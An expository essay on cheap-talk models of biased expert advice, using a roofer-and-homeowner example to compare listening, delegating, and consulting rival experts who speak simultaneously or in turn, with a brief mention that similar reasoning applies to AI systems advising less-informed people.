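# Competing advocates as a check on better-informed delegates

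## Why does a better-informed delegate tell its principal less than it knows?

Decision-makers often depend on people who know more than they do and have a stake in the result. One old remedy is to consult rivals, as when a court hears a lawyer for each side or a legislature takes advice from committee members who disagree. Economists and political scientists have modeled this remedy mathematically since the 1980s, and AI researchers now apply similar reasoning to AI systems that know more than the people they serve. The models build on a simpler case with a single adviser, and any system of rivals has to reduce the decision-maker's loss below what it is in that case.

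Suppose a homeowner with a leaking roof has to decide how much repair work to order. She can't judge that from the ground, but a roofer who has been up the ladder can. The homeowner is the *principal*, the party that needs the decision made well and knows less than those it consults. The roofer is an *expert* because he knows something relevant that she does not and cares what she decides. If she entrusts the advice or the decision itself to him, he is also her *delegate*. He agrees that a worse roof calls for a bigger job, but he always wants the job to be somewhat bigger than is best for her. That difference is his *bias*, b, and whatever she loses because his aims differ from hers is the *agency loss*.

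A delegate's interests often differ from its principal's. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) gives the example of investment banks, which regularly advise on the mergers and share issues from which they profit. The delegate can also be an AI system that knows a company's software better than the manager who relies on it. Such a system is biased in this sense if the decisions it favours differ systematically from those that are best for the manager, whether or not it "wants" anything.

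### The model

The standard treatment comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In its simplest version the decision is a single number. Let 1 stand for $10,000 of roofing work, and let t, the *state*, be the amount of work the roof really needs. The roofer sees t exactly. The homeowner knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. He sends her a message, she hears it, and she chooses an amount of work, y. Their losses are:

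- principal's loss = (y − t)²
- expert's loss = (y − t − b)²

Squaring means that a $2,000 error hurts four times as much as a $1,000 error. The homeowner knows how biased the roofer is but not what condition the roof is in. His message is *cheap talk*, a statement that he loses nothing by making and that she cannot check.

Let b be 0.1, so that the roofer always wants $1,000 more work than the roof needs. (*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) used this as one of two values in a laboratory experiment with paid volunteers.) To predict what the two will do, economists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In equilibrium, the homeowner works out which states would have led the roofer to send the message she heard, then chooses their average, which minimizes her expected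 squared error. Given how she will respond, no other message would serve the roofer better.

### Why an exact report fails

Suppose the roofer gives an exact figure and the homeowner acts on it. When the roof needs $4,000 of work, he would like her to order $5,000, so he says $5,000. If she expected this and subtracted $1,000 from every figure, he would add $2,000 instead. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a political example, in which an adviser who favours intervention tells the president that the conflict is very serious instead of admitting that preference.

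A delegate can still be honest if the smallest possible lie is too big to be worth telling. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, uses a scale with only four possible states, a quarter apart. On that scale, a roofer with a bias of 0.1 tells the truth, because an honest report leaves the decision 0.1 short of what he wants, while exaggerating by one step would overshoot it by 0.15. Wolitzky's own expert has a bias of 3/16, so he does better by exaggerating, which brings the decision within 1/16 of what he wants. If the steps become finer while the bias stays the same, the delegate eventually stops being honest. On a continuous scale a smaller lie is always available, so the two parties need another way to make reports coarse, and they can do this with vague language.

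If the roofer can say only "low" or "high", the obvious dividing line is 0.5. A homeowner who believes him orders 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high", the midpoints of the two halves. But a roofer who has found 0.45 would like 0.55, which is nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so he says "high". He does the same for everything above 0.4. Once she realises this, she changes her two orders to 0.2 and 0.7, and he starts saying "high" for everything above 0.35. The dividing line keeps moving down, half as far each time, and settles at 0.3.

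There the homeowner orders 0.15 ($1,500) on "low" and 0.65 ($6,500) on "high". A roofer who has found exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both decisions, so he doesn't care which message he sends. With a slightly better roof he prefers 0.15, and with a slightly worse one 0.65. Nobody gains by departing. For any bias, the condition is that the decision the expert prefers at the cutoff c must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

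c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

The range for "low" is narrower than the range for "high". Saying "low" goes against the roofer's interest, so he can be fairly precise when he says it. He is tempted to exaggerate by saying "high", so that message has to cover so many bad roofs, and lead to so large an order, that he would rather not send it when the roof is decent.

How much does the homeowner lose? Within a range of length L, the squared distance from the midpoint averages L²/12. The state falls in the lower range with probability 0.3 and in the upper with probability 0.7, so her expected loss is

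0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.0308.

An expected loss of 0.0308 corresponds to a typical error of about $1,750. If she had heard nothing, she would have ordered 0.5, and her expected loss would have been 1/12, or 0.0833. The biased salesman's vague report removes more than 60 percent of that loss. The remaining 0.0308 is all agency loss, because he knows the exact figure and her loss would be zero if he had no bias.

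He could not add a "medium" at this bias. The indifference condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4, so three ranges would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. In general, k ranges require b to be below 1/(2k(k − 1)), which is 1/4 for two ranges and 1/12 for three.

A cleverer code would not help either, because Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium divides the scale into ranges in this way. Any two decisions the expert can bring about have to lie some distance apart. If they were too close together, there would be states in which the principal ought to take the lower one and the expert would steer her to the higher. (Crawford and Sobel also proved that such equilibria exist for every number of ranges up to a maximum. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in that proof and supplied a correct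 one; the theorem stands.)

At b = 0.25 the cutoff formula gives zero. A roofer who always wants $2,500 too much would say "high" about any roof with the slightest fault. "High" therefore carries no information, and the homeowner does best to order 0.5 whatever he says. The same holds for any larger bias.

### Who gains from the vagueness?

The roofer doesn't gain by telling the homeowner less than he knows. She always orders the average of the states that fit his message, so over many roofs her orders average exactly what the roofs need, without the extra $1,000 he wants. Her errors hurt him too, so his expected loss is 0.0308 from those errors plus 0.01 from missing the extra $1,000, or 0.0408. If he could bind himself in advance to report exactly, he would lose only 0.01. But once he has seen the roof he has a reason to inflate the figure, and because she knows this, she can't rely on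 an exact report and both are worse off.

Every cheap-talk game also has a worse equilibrium, called babbling, in which the expert's words bear no relation to the state and the principal ignores them. It sustains itself because the expert has no reason to speak carefully to someone who isn't listening. The figure of 0.0308 rests on the usual assumption that the parties settle on the most informative equilibrium, which both prefer here.

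Wolitzky presents an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives this practice some support. Under babbling, the homeowner orders $5,000 of work even when the roofer finds no damage and wants only $1,000. He would rather admit that the roof is sound and get no work, and she has good reason to believe him because nobody suspects a roofer of understating the damage. Babbling therefore looks fragile. With two ranges, he is no longer tempted to admit it, because saying "low" gets him $1,500, which is closer to $1,000 than zero is.

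### Handing over the decision

The homeowner could instead stop asking and let the roofer decide. He would then always do t + 0.1 of work, which is $1,000 more than she wants. Her loss would be b² = 0.01, about a third of what she loses by listening. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that the principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as their aims don't conflict too much relative to her uncertainty. Battaglini and colleagues give the expected loss from listening, when the expert can distinguish N ranges, as 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. With two or more ranges, the second term alone is at least b², which is the expected loss from delegating. So in the roof example, whenever the roofer has anything credible to say, the principal loses less by letting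 him decide than by listening to him.

| Bias b | Ranges the expert can credibly distinguish | Loss from listening | Loss from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The homeowner does better by handing over the decision until b passes about 0.29, and by then the expert's advice is already useless. The proportional advantage is greatest when the bias is small, because a nearly loyal expert does almost no harm when he makes the decision, yet the homeowner still can't take his exact figures at face value.

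Delegation requires the homeowner to give up the power to change the roofer's order. If he orders materials for $6,000 of work, she can infer that the roof needs $5,000, and she will want to cut the order. If he expects her to cut it, he orders more, and the order becomes cheap talk again. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that in the quadratic model, a principal who is free to override the expert's recommendation will want to do so if there is any misalignment at all. Dessein likewise found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A limit fixed beforehand, however, can help. If the homeowner tells the roofer to do what he thinks right up to $9,000, and sticks to that limit, her loss falls slightly, to about 0.0087.

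People seem to find this advice hard to follow. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which subjects gave up expected earnings to keep control. Some of that reluctance may be reasonable outside the laboratory, because the case for handing over a decision depends on knowing the delegate's bias. A homeowner who thought the roofer's bias was 0.1 when it was really 0.5 would lose 0.25 by letting him decide. If she had kept the decision and listened to his advice under the same mistaken belief, he would have said "high" about every roof and she would have lost about 0.106. Similarly, a manager can refuse a change to the company's software if an AI system only recommends it, but not if the system makes the change itself.

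The comparison also depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* finds that when a choice has only two options, such as whether to fund a project, and the principal is uninformed, informative advice and outright delegation lead to the same outcome. The figures also change when the two parties deal with each other repeatedly. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the expert can then tell the truth in exchange for a compromise, in which the principal adds a fixed share of the bias, at most half, to what she would choose for herself. For the roofer, that is at most $500 of extra work per roof and a loss of no more than 0.0025. A homeowner who buys one roof in thirty years can't offer him that bargain, but a landlord with many buildings might be able to.

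### Evidence, and a second opinion

The roofer can say the boards are rotten whether or not they are, but he can photograph rotten boards only if there are some. The photograph is *checkable evidence*, which an expert can withhold but not forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the study of such evidence and the study of cheap talk as the two main branches of the theory. Evidence matters most with an *advocate*, an expert who is paid for, or prefers, one particular decision. The roofer is not quite an advocate, since the job he wants depends on the roof. A salesman who wanted the largest possible order whatever the roof was like would say the same thing to every customer, so his words alone would tell the homeowner nothing.

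*Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists three ways for a principal who has only an expert's word to learn more: a longer exchange with the expert, a contract, or advice from additional experts. The homeowner might ask her insurer's assessor, who has also inspected the roof and would like the bill to be $1,000 too low. He is no less biased than the roofer, but in the opposite direction, and Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that adding a second expert with an opposing bias improves on consulting one alone unless both experts are extreme. Consulting both is worthwhile only if it brings her loss below the 0.0308 she gets by listening to the roofer alone and the 0.01 she could get by leaving the decision to him.

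## When do two experts with opposed biases reveal more than one?

The assessor has seen the same boards as the roofer. The standard models of rival experts assume that both know t exactly, so the assessor can't tell the homeowner anything the roofer couldn't. If the roofer were honest, the homeowner would have no use for the assessor, as Krishna and Morgan point out. The assessor can help only by changing what the roofer has an incentive to say, and the roofer has the same effect on him.

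She could get some benefit just by keeping the two men ignorant of each other. The roofer, with his bias of +0.1, would say "low" or "high" with a dividing line at 0.3, as he does when he advises alone. The assessor, with the opposite bias of −0.1, would draw the line at 0.7. From the two reports, she would learn whether the roof needs less than $3,000 of work, more than $7,000, or something in between. Her expected loss would fall from 0.0308 to about 0.0098, slightly less than the 0.0100 she would lose by letting the roofer decide. But roofers and assessors tend to find out about each other, and then each takes the other's report into account when choosing his own.

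### Two sealed figures

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1989) did the pioneering work on this problem. They wanted to explain why a legislature might take advice on a bill from committee members who disagree. In their model, as Battaglini and colleagues set it out, two members know what each policy would do. One wants a policy b higher than the legislature's ideal and the other wants it b lower. They report at the same time, and the legislature can then choose any policy it likes. (Gilligan and Krehbiel also studied a rule that limits it to one member's proposal or the status quo.)

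In the roof example, each man hands the homeowner a sealed figure. If the figures match, she believes them and orders that amount. If they differ, she decides she has learned nothing and orders $5,000, as she would have without advice.

If a roof needs $2,000 of work, the roofer would like the order to be $3,000. If he reports anything other than $2,000, his figure won't match the assessor's and the order will rise to $5,000, which is $2,000 more than he wants. An honest figure leaves him only $1,000 short, so he gives it. The assessor would like $1,000 and has even less reason to cause a mismatch. But if the roof needs $4,000 of work, the roofer would like $5,000, and he can get it by reporting any wrong figure.

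In general, the roofer gains from a clash when ½ is closer than t to the order he wants, t + b. That happens when t lies between ½ − 2b and ½. The assessor gains from one when t lies between ½ and ½ + 2b. For roofs within 2b of the middle, here from $3,000 to $7,000, the two men therefore tell her nothing more exact than that, and she orders $5,000. Outside that band she learns the precise figure. The band is 4b wide, and the squared error within it averages (4b)²/12, so her expected loss is

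4b × (4b)²/12 = 16b³/3.

At b = 0.1 the loss is 0.0053, a typical error of about $730. The loss grows with the cube of the bias, so at b = 0.2 it is already 0.0427, slightly more than the 0.0400 she would lose by handing over the decision, and the uninformative band runs from $1,000 to $9,000. In this equilibrium, consulting the two advisers is better than delegating only when b is below 3/16. At b = ¼ the band covers the whole scale.

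The homeowner orders $5,000 of work after a clash because she thinks a clash tells her nothing, not because she has committed to doing so. In equilibrium the figures always match, so no experience could prove her wrong, and the modeller is free to choose what she would believe if they differed. Gilligan and Krehbiel chose about the simplest belief available, but it makes her ignore useful information. If the two men gave figures of $8,900 and $9,000, she would order $5,000 even though both had told her that the roof is in terrible shape.

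### Speaking in turn

Krishna and Morgan had the experts speak publicly, one after the other, and gave the decision-maker a more useful way to interpret disagreement. Suppose the assessor names a figure first. The roofer can agree, or he can override the assessor by asking for at least 2b more, here $2,000, in which case the homeowner orders what the roofer asks for. If he asks for a smaller increase, she ignores him and orders the assessor's figure.

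Consider again the roof that needs $4,000. The assessor would like the order to be $3,000 and the roofer would like $5,000.

| Assessor's figure | Roofer's best reply | Order |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Overrides with $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $3,000 | Overrides with $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $3,500 | Overrides with $5,500 | $5,500 |
| $4,000 | Concurs | $4,000 |
| $4,500 | Concurs | $4,500 |

If the assessor reports $500 less than the truth, the order goes up by $1,500. A bigger understatement gives the roofer exactly what he wants. An overstatement only moves the order further from the assessor's ideal, so he does best to report $4,000.

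The minimum override has to be exactly 2b. When the assessor is honest, concurring leaves the roofer b short of his ideal and the smallest permitted override takes him b past it, so he is indifferent between the two. With a lower minimum he would override honest reports, and with a higher one the assessor could understate slightly without being overridden. The construction therefore depends on the roofer always breaking this tie in the homeowner's favour.

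Near the top of the scale the threat runs out. If the roof needs $9,000, the roofer would have to be able to push the order to $11,000, and the homeowner would never order that much because she knows that no roof needs more than $10,000. So for any roof above 1 − 2b, here $8,000, the assessor reveals only that it is in that top band, and she orders $9,000, the midpoint. (If he names a figure below $8,000 instead, the roofer overrides him and the order comes out above $9,000.) Below 1 − 2b she learns everything. The hidden band is 2b wide, so her expected loss is

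2b × (2b)²/12 = 2b³/3,

or 0.0007 at b = 0.1. That is an eighth of what she loses in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, and a typical error of about $260.

Only the roofer's bias enters this calculation, because only his threat to override the assessor keeps the assessor honest. An insurer who wanted to pay for no repairs, whatever the state of the roof, would serve her just as well by speaking first, although his advice would be worthless on its own. Speaking in turn also benefits both experts, reducing each one's expected loss from 0.0408 when the roofer advises alone to 0.0107.

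Speaking in turn can also draw information from experts who would reveal none alone. At b = 0.3, neither the roofer nor the assessor can say anything credible alone, and the homeowner also learns nothing in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium. If the roofer and the assessor speak in turn, she learns the exact figure for every roof that needs less than $4,000, and her loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0180.

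### Can she learn everything?

Krishna and Morgan proved that if each expert speaks once and the second has heard the first, there is no equilibrium with *full revelation*, in which the principal always learns everything relevant that the experts know. The difficulty is again at the top of the scale. Suppose she always learned the truth, and compare a roof that needs $9,500 with one that needs $9,600. In front of the worse roof, the assessor could say what he would have said about the better one. To deter him, the roofer needs a reply that brings the order to at least $9,600. But he would use the same reply in front of the better roof, where he would like $10,500 and any increase suits him. The $9,500 roof would then get too large an order, which contradicts the assumption.

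When two experts submit sealed reports, neither can fit his report to the other's. Krishna and Morgan found in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) that a legislature free to choose any policy can get full efficiency from committee members with opposed biases. Whenever the members' reports disagree, the legislature chooses a policy that hurts whoever caused the disagreement, even though it can't tell who did.

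Suppose the assessor writes $4,000 and the roofer writes $5,000. Perhaps the roof needs $4,000 and the roofer is exaggerating. He wants $5,000, and honesty would have gotten him $4,000, so any order between $4,000 and $6,000 would reward him for exaggerating. Or perhaps the roof needs $5,000 and the assessor is understating. Then any order between $3,000 and $5,000 would reward the assessor. An order of $3,000 or less, or of $6,000 or more, would reward neither.

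Battaglini and colleagues give the general conditions in an appendix. These exclude two stretches of the scale, each 2b long. The two stretches cover at most 4b, so the homeowner can always find an order that deters both men if b is no more than ¼. With larger biases she sometimes can't. For example, if b is 0.3 and the assessor reports $5,000 while the roofer reports $5,500, no order from zero to $10,000 deters both men.

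So rivals with moderate biases can, in theory, bring her loss to zero. But when she reads $4,000 and $5,000, she must conclude that the roof needs either $6,000 or more, or $3,000 or less, though neither man has said so. I doubt many homeowners would reason that way, and Krishna and Morgan note that the slightest error in what the experts observe destroys the equilibrium.

 

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) also finds an advantage in simultaneous reports, in a different problem. A judge hears one real expert and one quack without knowing which is which. For part of the range the paper covers, truth-telling serves the judge worse when the two speak in turn than when they report simultaneously.

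The homeowner's expected losses under each arrangement are as follows, with the two experts' biases equal and opposite.

| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to one adviser | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Handing one adviser the decision | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Two sealed figures, where a clash means nothing (Gilligan and Krehbiel) | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two advisers speaking in turn (Krishna and Morgan) | 0.0007 | 0.0053 |
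| Two sealed figures, with full revelation | 0 | 0 |

Having the experts speak in turn is better than handing over the decision at every level of bias for which speaking in turn works. The homeowner also keeps control of the order, so she doesn't have to promise not to overrule the roofer.

### Two advisers who lean the same way

Suppose she replaces the assessor with another contractor, so that both advisers want a bigger job than she does. Krishna and Morgan give an example with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, or $250 and about $1,100. The less biased contractor, advising alone, can credibly distinguish four ranges, divided at $1,000, $3,000 and $6,000, which leaves her with a loss of 0.0083. The more biased one, advising alone, can distinguish only two, which leaves her with a loss of 0.0332.

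If the less biased contractor speaks first, the best equilibrium that uses what both say still has four ranges, but the dividing lines fall to about $140, $1,280 and $3,420. Every roof that needs more than $3,420 of work now gets the same order. Her loss is 0.0247, about three times what it would be if she had not called the second contractor.

If both contractors preferred the larger order for roofs just below the line dividing it from a smaller one, the first would report a roof just above the line and the second would agree. So for a roof at any dividing line, the less biased contractor must like the smaller order at least as much as the larger. When he advises alone, he likes the two equally there. The more biased contractor can draw a line of his own only where the less biased one strictly prefers the smaller order, which is lower on the scale. This lowers the other lines too and leaves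 a very wide range at the top.

She can always ignore the more biased contractor and return to a loss of 0.0083, but listening to him can't reduce it further, however close the two biases are. Krishna and Morgan's proof covers equilibria in which a worse roof never gets a smaller order. They also found an equilibrium that breaks this condition, with biases of 11/160 and 3/20, in which roofs that need between $2,800 and $3,400 of work get less than roofs that need between $1,000 and $2,800. The less biased contractor understates the damage to these worse roofs because he fears that his colleague would otherwise push the order to $6,700. Even in this equilibrium, her loss is about 0.027, compared with 0.022 if she consults only the less biased contractor.

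Sealed figures would help her here as well. If she orders the smaller of the two amounts, neither contractor gains by exaggerating alone, because the other's honest figure caps the order. The cap no longer works if they speak in turn, because the first adds a little to the truth, confident that the second will repeat the inflated figure.

### Extremists, and who speaks last

Krishna and Morgan call an expert an *extremist* if, whatever the roof is like, he prefers the largest possible order to the right one, or the smallest possible order if he leans the other way. In the roof example, an extremist has a bias of at least 0.5 in either direction. When both experts are extremists and speak in turn, the homeowner learns nothing, because an override must move the order by at least 2b to be a credible threat, and for an extremist 2b is at least the length of the entire scale. Krishna and Morgan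 named this the "crossfire effect" after *Crossfire*, a television talk show that set a right-wing partisan against a left-wing one.

This is a serious limit, because advocates have extreme biases by definition. A claimant's lawyer wants the highest award and a defendant's lawyer wants the lowest, whatever happened. If they could offer only their word, a judge in this model would learn nothing from hearing both.

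An extremist does no harm if he speaks first. Suppose the assessor's bias is −½ and the roofer's is ⅓. If the assessor speaks first and the roofer second, the homeowner learns the exact figure for every roof that needs less than about $3,300, and her loss falls from 0.0833 to about 0.025. If the roofer speaks first, she learns nothing about any roof, because the assessor must now threaten to override the roofer, and his bias is too large for any override to be credible. The less biased expert should therefore speak last, at least when the other is an extremist. Krishna and Morgan expected their construction to work with more than two experts, provided that the least biased did not speak first, but they left open whether extra experts could improve on it.

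### The right of reply

Speaking in turn hides the worst roofs because the roofer can threaten only to raise the order, and an order near $10,000 has no room to rise. The assessor would threaten to lower it, and the orders for those roofs could fall a long way. Krishna and Morgan showed in the published version of their paper that opposed experts can reveal everything in an extended debate that allows rebuttal.

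In the roof example, a debate of this kind could begin with the assessor. If the roof needs less than $5,000, he names the figure, and the roofer can concur or override him with a figure at least $2,000 higher, as before. If it needs more, the assessor says only that, and the roofer names the figure. The assessor can then concur or cut the roofer's figure by at least $2,000.

Suppose the roof needs $9,000 of work, which the homeowner could not have learned without the rebuttal. The roofer wants $10,000 and the assessor wants $8,000. If the roofer says $9,000, the assessor gains nothing by cutting it to $7,000, so he agrees. If the roofer says $9,500, the assessor cuts it to $7,500, and the roofer ends up worse off than if he had said $9,000.

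The assessor also can't gain by starting the wrong branch of the debate. If the roof needs $3,000 and he says it needs more than $5,000, the roofer can still name $3,000, and the assessor is no better off. If it needs $6,000 and he says $4,500, the roofer overrides him with $7,000.

The dividing point must leave room for a cut of twice the assessor's bias below it and an increase of twice the roofer's bias above it. Both fit on the scale only if the sizes of the two biases add up to at most ½. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) likewise notes that Krishna and Morgan's rebuttal procedure reveals everything only if the experts' aims are sufficiently aligned. In that paper's own model, where an expert's report can carry a cost, communication remains efficient even when the experts want the same decision whatever the state.

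### Which equilibrium?

All of these models also have a babbling equilibrium, in which the homeowner believes nobody. With sealed figures and b = 0.1, she might lose 0.0833 by ignoring both experts, 0.0308 by listening to only one, 0.0053 in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, or nothing under full revelation. The people, their biases and the procedure are the same in all four cases, which differ only in how she reads the reports and how the experts expect her to read them.

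The homeowner and her advisers have to find the most informative equilibrium before they can settle on it. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, she only has to give up when the experts disagree, while under full revelation she has to work out, for each pair of conflicting figures, an order that neither man could have wanted to provoke. Her loss should also rise steeply with the experts' bias in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, but stay at zero under full revelation until b passes ¼. Battaglini and colleagues designed their laboratory experiment partly to test which prediction matches people's behaviour.

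## Does the result survive several issues, imperfect knowledge and unknown biases?

So far the homeowner has had a single number to choose. Suppose her walls are damp as well, and she must decide how much to spend on the roof and how much on the walls. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that adding a second issue usually improves her position. When a decision covers two or more issues, two experts can reveal everything they know for almost any pair of biases, however large.

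Suppose a house needs $3,000 of work on the roof and $5,000 on the walls, written as (3, 5) in thousands of dollars. The roofer still wants her to spend $1,000 too much on the roof but agrees with her about the walls, so his bias is (1, 0). A general builder wants her to spend an extra $1,000 on each, so his bias is (1, 1). Both men have inspected the house. The roofer would like her to order (4, 5), and the builder would like her to order (4, 6).

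She asks the roofer only what the whole job should cost, and the builder only what the roof should cost. She then spends the builder's figure on the roof and the rest of the roofer's total on the walls. If both are honest, the roofer says 8 and the builder says 3, so she spends 3 on the roof and 5 on the walls.

The roofer would love a bigger roof job, but the builder's figure has already fixed the roof. If the roofer says 9, the extra $1,000 goes on the walls, where he doesn't want it. The builder would love a bigger total, but the roofer has fixed that, so if the builder puts the roof at 4, the walls lose $1,000. In squared losses:

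- roofer's loss from reporting 8 + d: (3 − 4)² + (5 + d − 5)² = 1 + d²
- builder's loss from reporting 3 + e: (3 + e − 4)² + (5 − e − 6)² = 2 + 2e²

Both losses are smallest when d and e are zero. If the roofer wanted an extra $50,000 on the roof, his loss would be 2,500 + d², and he would still do best to tell the truth. (A pure advocate, who cared about the roof budget and nothing else, would have no reason to lie about the total, but no reason to get it right either.)

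In the general method, each expert can move the decision only at right angles to his own bias. The roofer's report moves the order along (0, 1) and the builder's moves it along (1, −1), and the true state is 8 × (0, 1) + 3 × (1, −1). Each man reports the quantity that the other wants to inflate. The homeowner needs to know the direction of each bias but not its size. The experts also need to know the directions, as Battaglini points out in his 1999 working paper of the same title, though neither needs to know the size of the other's bias. Vespa and Wilson (2016) later tested in a laboratory whether people can work out such a division of questions.

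She needs the builder too, because she can't rely on the roofer alone even for the wall figure, where he has no bias. Roofs and walls often rot together, so if he reports bad walls, she will infer that the roof is probably bad too and spend more on it. That gives him a reason to exaggerate the wall damage. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that such inferences from one issue to another limit communication. The builder's figure removes the roofer's reason to exaggerate because it determines the roof order, whatever the roofer says.

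Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter rules supplied facts about health and the environment and said almost nothing about jobs, while opponents talked almost entirely about unemployment in the car industry. Under Battaglini's construction, the House would have asked supporters about jobs and opponents about health, nearly the reverse of what each side volunteered. If the House learned much from the debate, it probably relied on something besides cheap talk, such as figures that members could check.

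One-issue models predict that a legislature learns most from committees whose views are close to its own, yet a study that Battaglini cites found a statistically significant ideological bias in a third of congressional committees. Models with several issues fit this finding better, because a committee whose views are far from the legislature's can still be informative, provided that another expert is biased in a different direction.

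### When the recipe fails

The insurer's assessor wants $1,000 less spent on the roof than she does and agrees with her about the walls, so his bias is (−1, 0), exactly opposite to the roofer's. If she consults both men, they will tell her the truth about the walls, but she can't rely on either to answer truthfully about the roof, so she has to use the one-issue methods for that. The lawyers for a claimant and a defendant are in the same position as the two men.

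In theory, the slightest difference in direction between the two men's biases is enough for the homeowner to work out both figures. But when the difference is small, small errors in their reports cause large errors in her order. If the builder's bias were (1, 0.1), the roofer would have to report the roof figure plus a tenth of the wall figure, here 3.5. The homeowner would subtract the builder's 3 and multiply the remaining 0.5 by ten to get the wall figure. A $100 error in either man's report would change the wall order by $1,000.

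The two men also have to submit sealed reports. If the roofer speaks first and the builder hears his total, the roofer can say 9, knowing that the builder will then put the roof at 3.5. The order becomes (3.5, 5.5), which both men prefer to (3, 5). Speaking in turn helped on a single issue because the second expert could keep the first honest, but here it lets the two men help each other. Battaglini found that speaking in turn is safe if the biases are at right angles, as when one man wants only a bigger roof job and the other only a bigger wall job.

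A secret agreement does less harm than it might, because the two men have reasons to break it. Both would prefer (4, 5) to the truth, and they could get it by saying 9 and 4. But if the roofer says 9, the builder does better by saying 3.5, and if the roofer foresees that, he does better by saying 8.5. Each correction halves the distance to the truth, and only when both reports are honest does neither man have a reason to change his. Battaglini proved that this holds generally when losses are squared, though it wouldn't hold if the two could sign a contract.

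### Reports that describe an impossible house

Battaglini's construction assumes that every pair of reports describes a possible state. But if the roofer puts the whole job at $8,000 and the builder puts the roof at $9,000, the walls would have to cost minus $1,000. Honest experts never produce such a pair, but how they expect her to respond to one affects whether they gain by lying, as with clashing figures on a single issue.

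Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, illustrate the problem using the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Under Battaglini's approach, the policymaker would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one, and give health care the rest. But if the right-wing analyst says 70 percent for education and the left-wing analyst says 40 percent for the military, the two shares add up to more than the whole budget.

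Here the policymaker can respond to any contradiction between the analysts by giving everything to health care, the worst outcome for both. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that when the range of states is bounded, experts with arbitrarily large biases can reveal everything only if the range contains such a common worst point.

Without one, large biases can stop her from learning the truth. Suppose the roof and the walls can each need anything from nothing to $10,000 of work. The builder now wants an extra $6,000 spent on each, and the assessor wants slightly less than the right amount spent on the roof. If a house needs no work, the builder prefers any other order to an order of nothing. Suppose he reports a little roof damage and the assessor reports none. If the builder is making the damage up, only an order of nothing would deter him. But if the damage is real and the assessor is hiding it,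 an order of nothing is what the assessor wants. No order deters both men, even though their biases are not parallel.

Full revelation is always possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance across the range of states. When there is one issue and both biases have size b, this gives the limit of ¼ from the previous section. So once the range has edges and no common worst point, the principal has to know roughly how large the biases are, as well as their directions.

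These equilibria can also require the principal to respond drastically when the experts disagree only slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore looked for equilibria in which nearly matching reports lead to a decision close to both. On a two-issue range with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no fully revealing equilibrium has this property, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. But they also showed that, with several issues and biases that are not exactly opposite, under mild conditions two experts can always give the principal some useful information even without full revelation, whatever the size of their biases.

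### Experts who can be wrong

If only the roof is at issue and each man has a 1 in 100 chance of inspecting the wrong house, their sealed figures will sometimes differ even when both are honest. The homeowner can then no longer interpret a difference however she likes. If both are honest and the assessor writes $4,000 and the roofer $6,000, one of them almost certainly inspected the wrong house, and she can't tell which. Her best choice is to order a $5,000 job, halfway between. But then a roofer who has found $4,000 of damage and wants a $5,000 job can get it by writing $6,000.

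Battaglini proved that on a single issue, no fully revealing equilibrium with truthful reports survives mistakes of this kind. If the biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium survives them, even with coded reports. The two-issue construction avoids the problem when every pair of reports describes a possible house. For example, if she hears a total of 8 and a roof figure of 4, she has no contradiction to explain.

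Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, give a single issue the same property by splitting one number into two pieces, each of very limited use alone. Let the roofer's and the assessor's biases be $500 in opposite directions, and divide the scale into 16 equal stretches with these codes, from the cheapest roofs to the most expensive:

| Roof needs | Codes, in rising order |
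|---|---|
| $0 to $2,500 | A1, B2, C3, D4 |
| $2,500 to $5,000 | A2, B3, C4, D1 |
| $5,000 to $7,500 | A3, B4, C1, D2 |
| $7,500 to $10,000 | A4, B1, C2, D3 |

The roofer reports only the letter and the assessor only the number. If the roof needs $4,000 of work, the truthful reports are C and 4, and the homeowner orders about $4,060 of work, the midpoint of the range labeled C4. Neither expert gains by changing his report alone. The roofer would like $4,500, but with the assessor reporting 4, the other letters would bring orders of about $2,190, $5,940 or $7,810, all further from what he wants. The assessor would like $3,500, but with the roofer reporting C, the other numbers would bring orders of about $1,560, $6,560 or $9,060, which are also further from what he wants.

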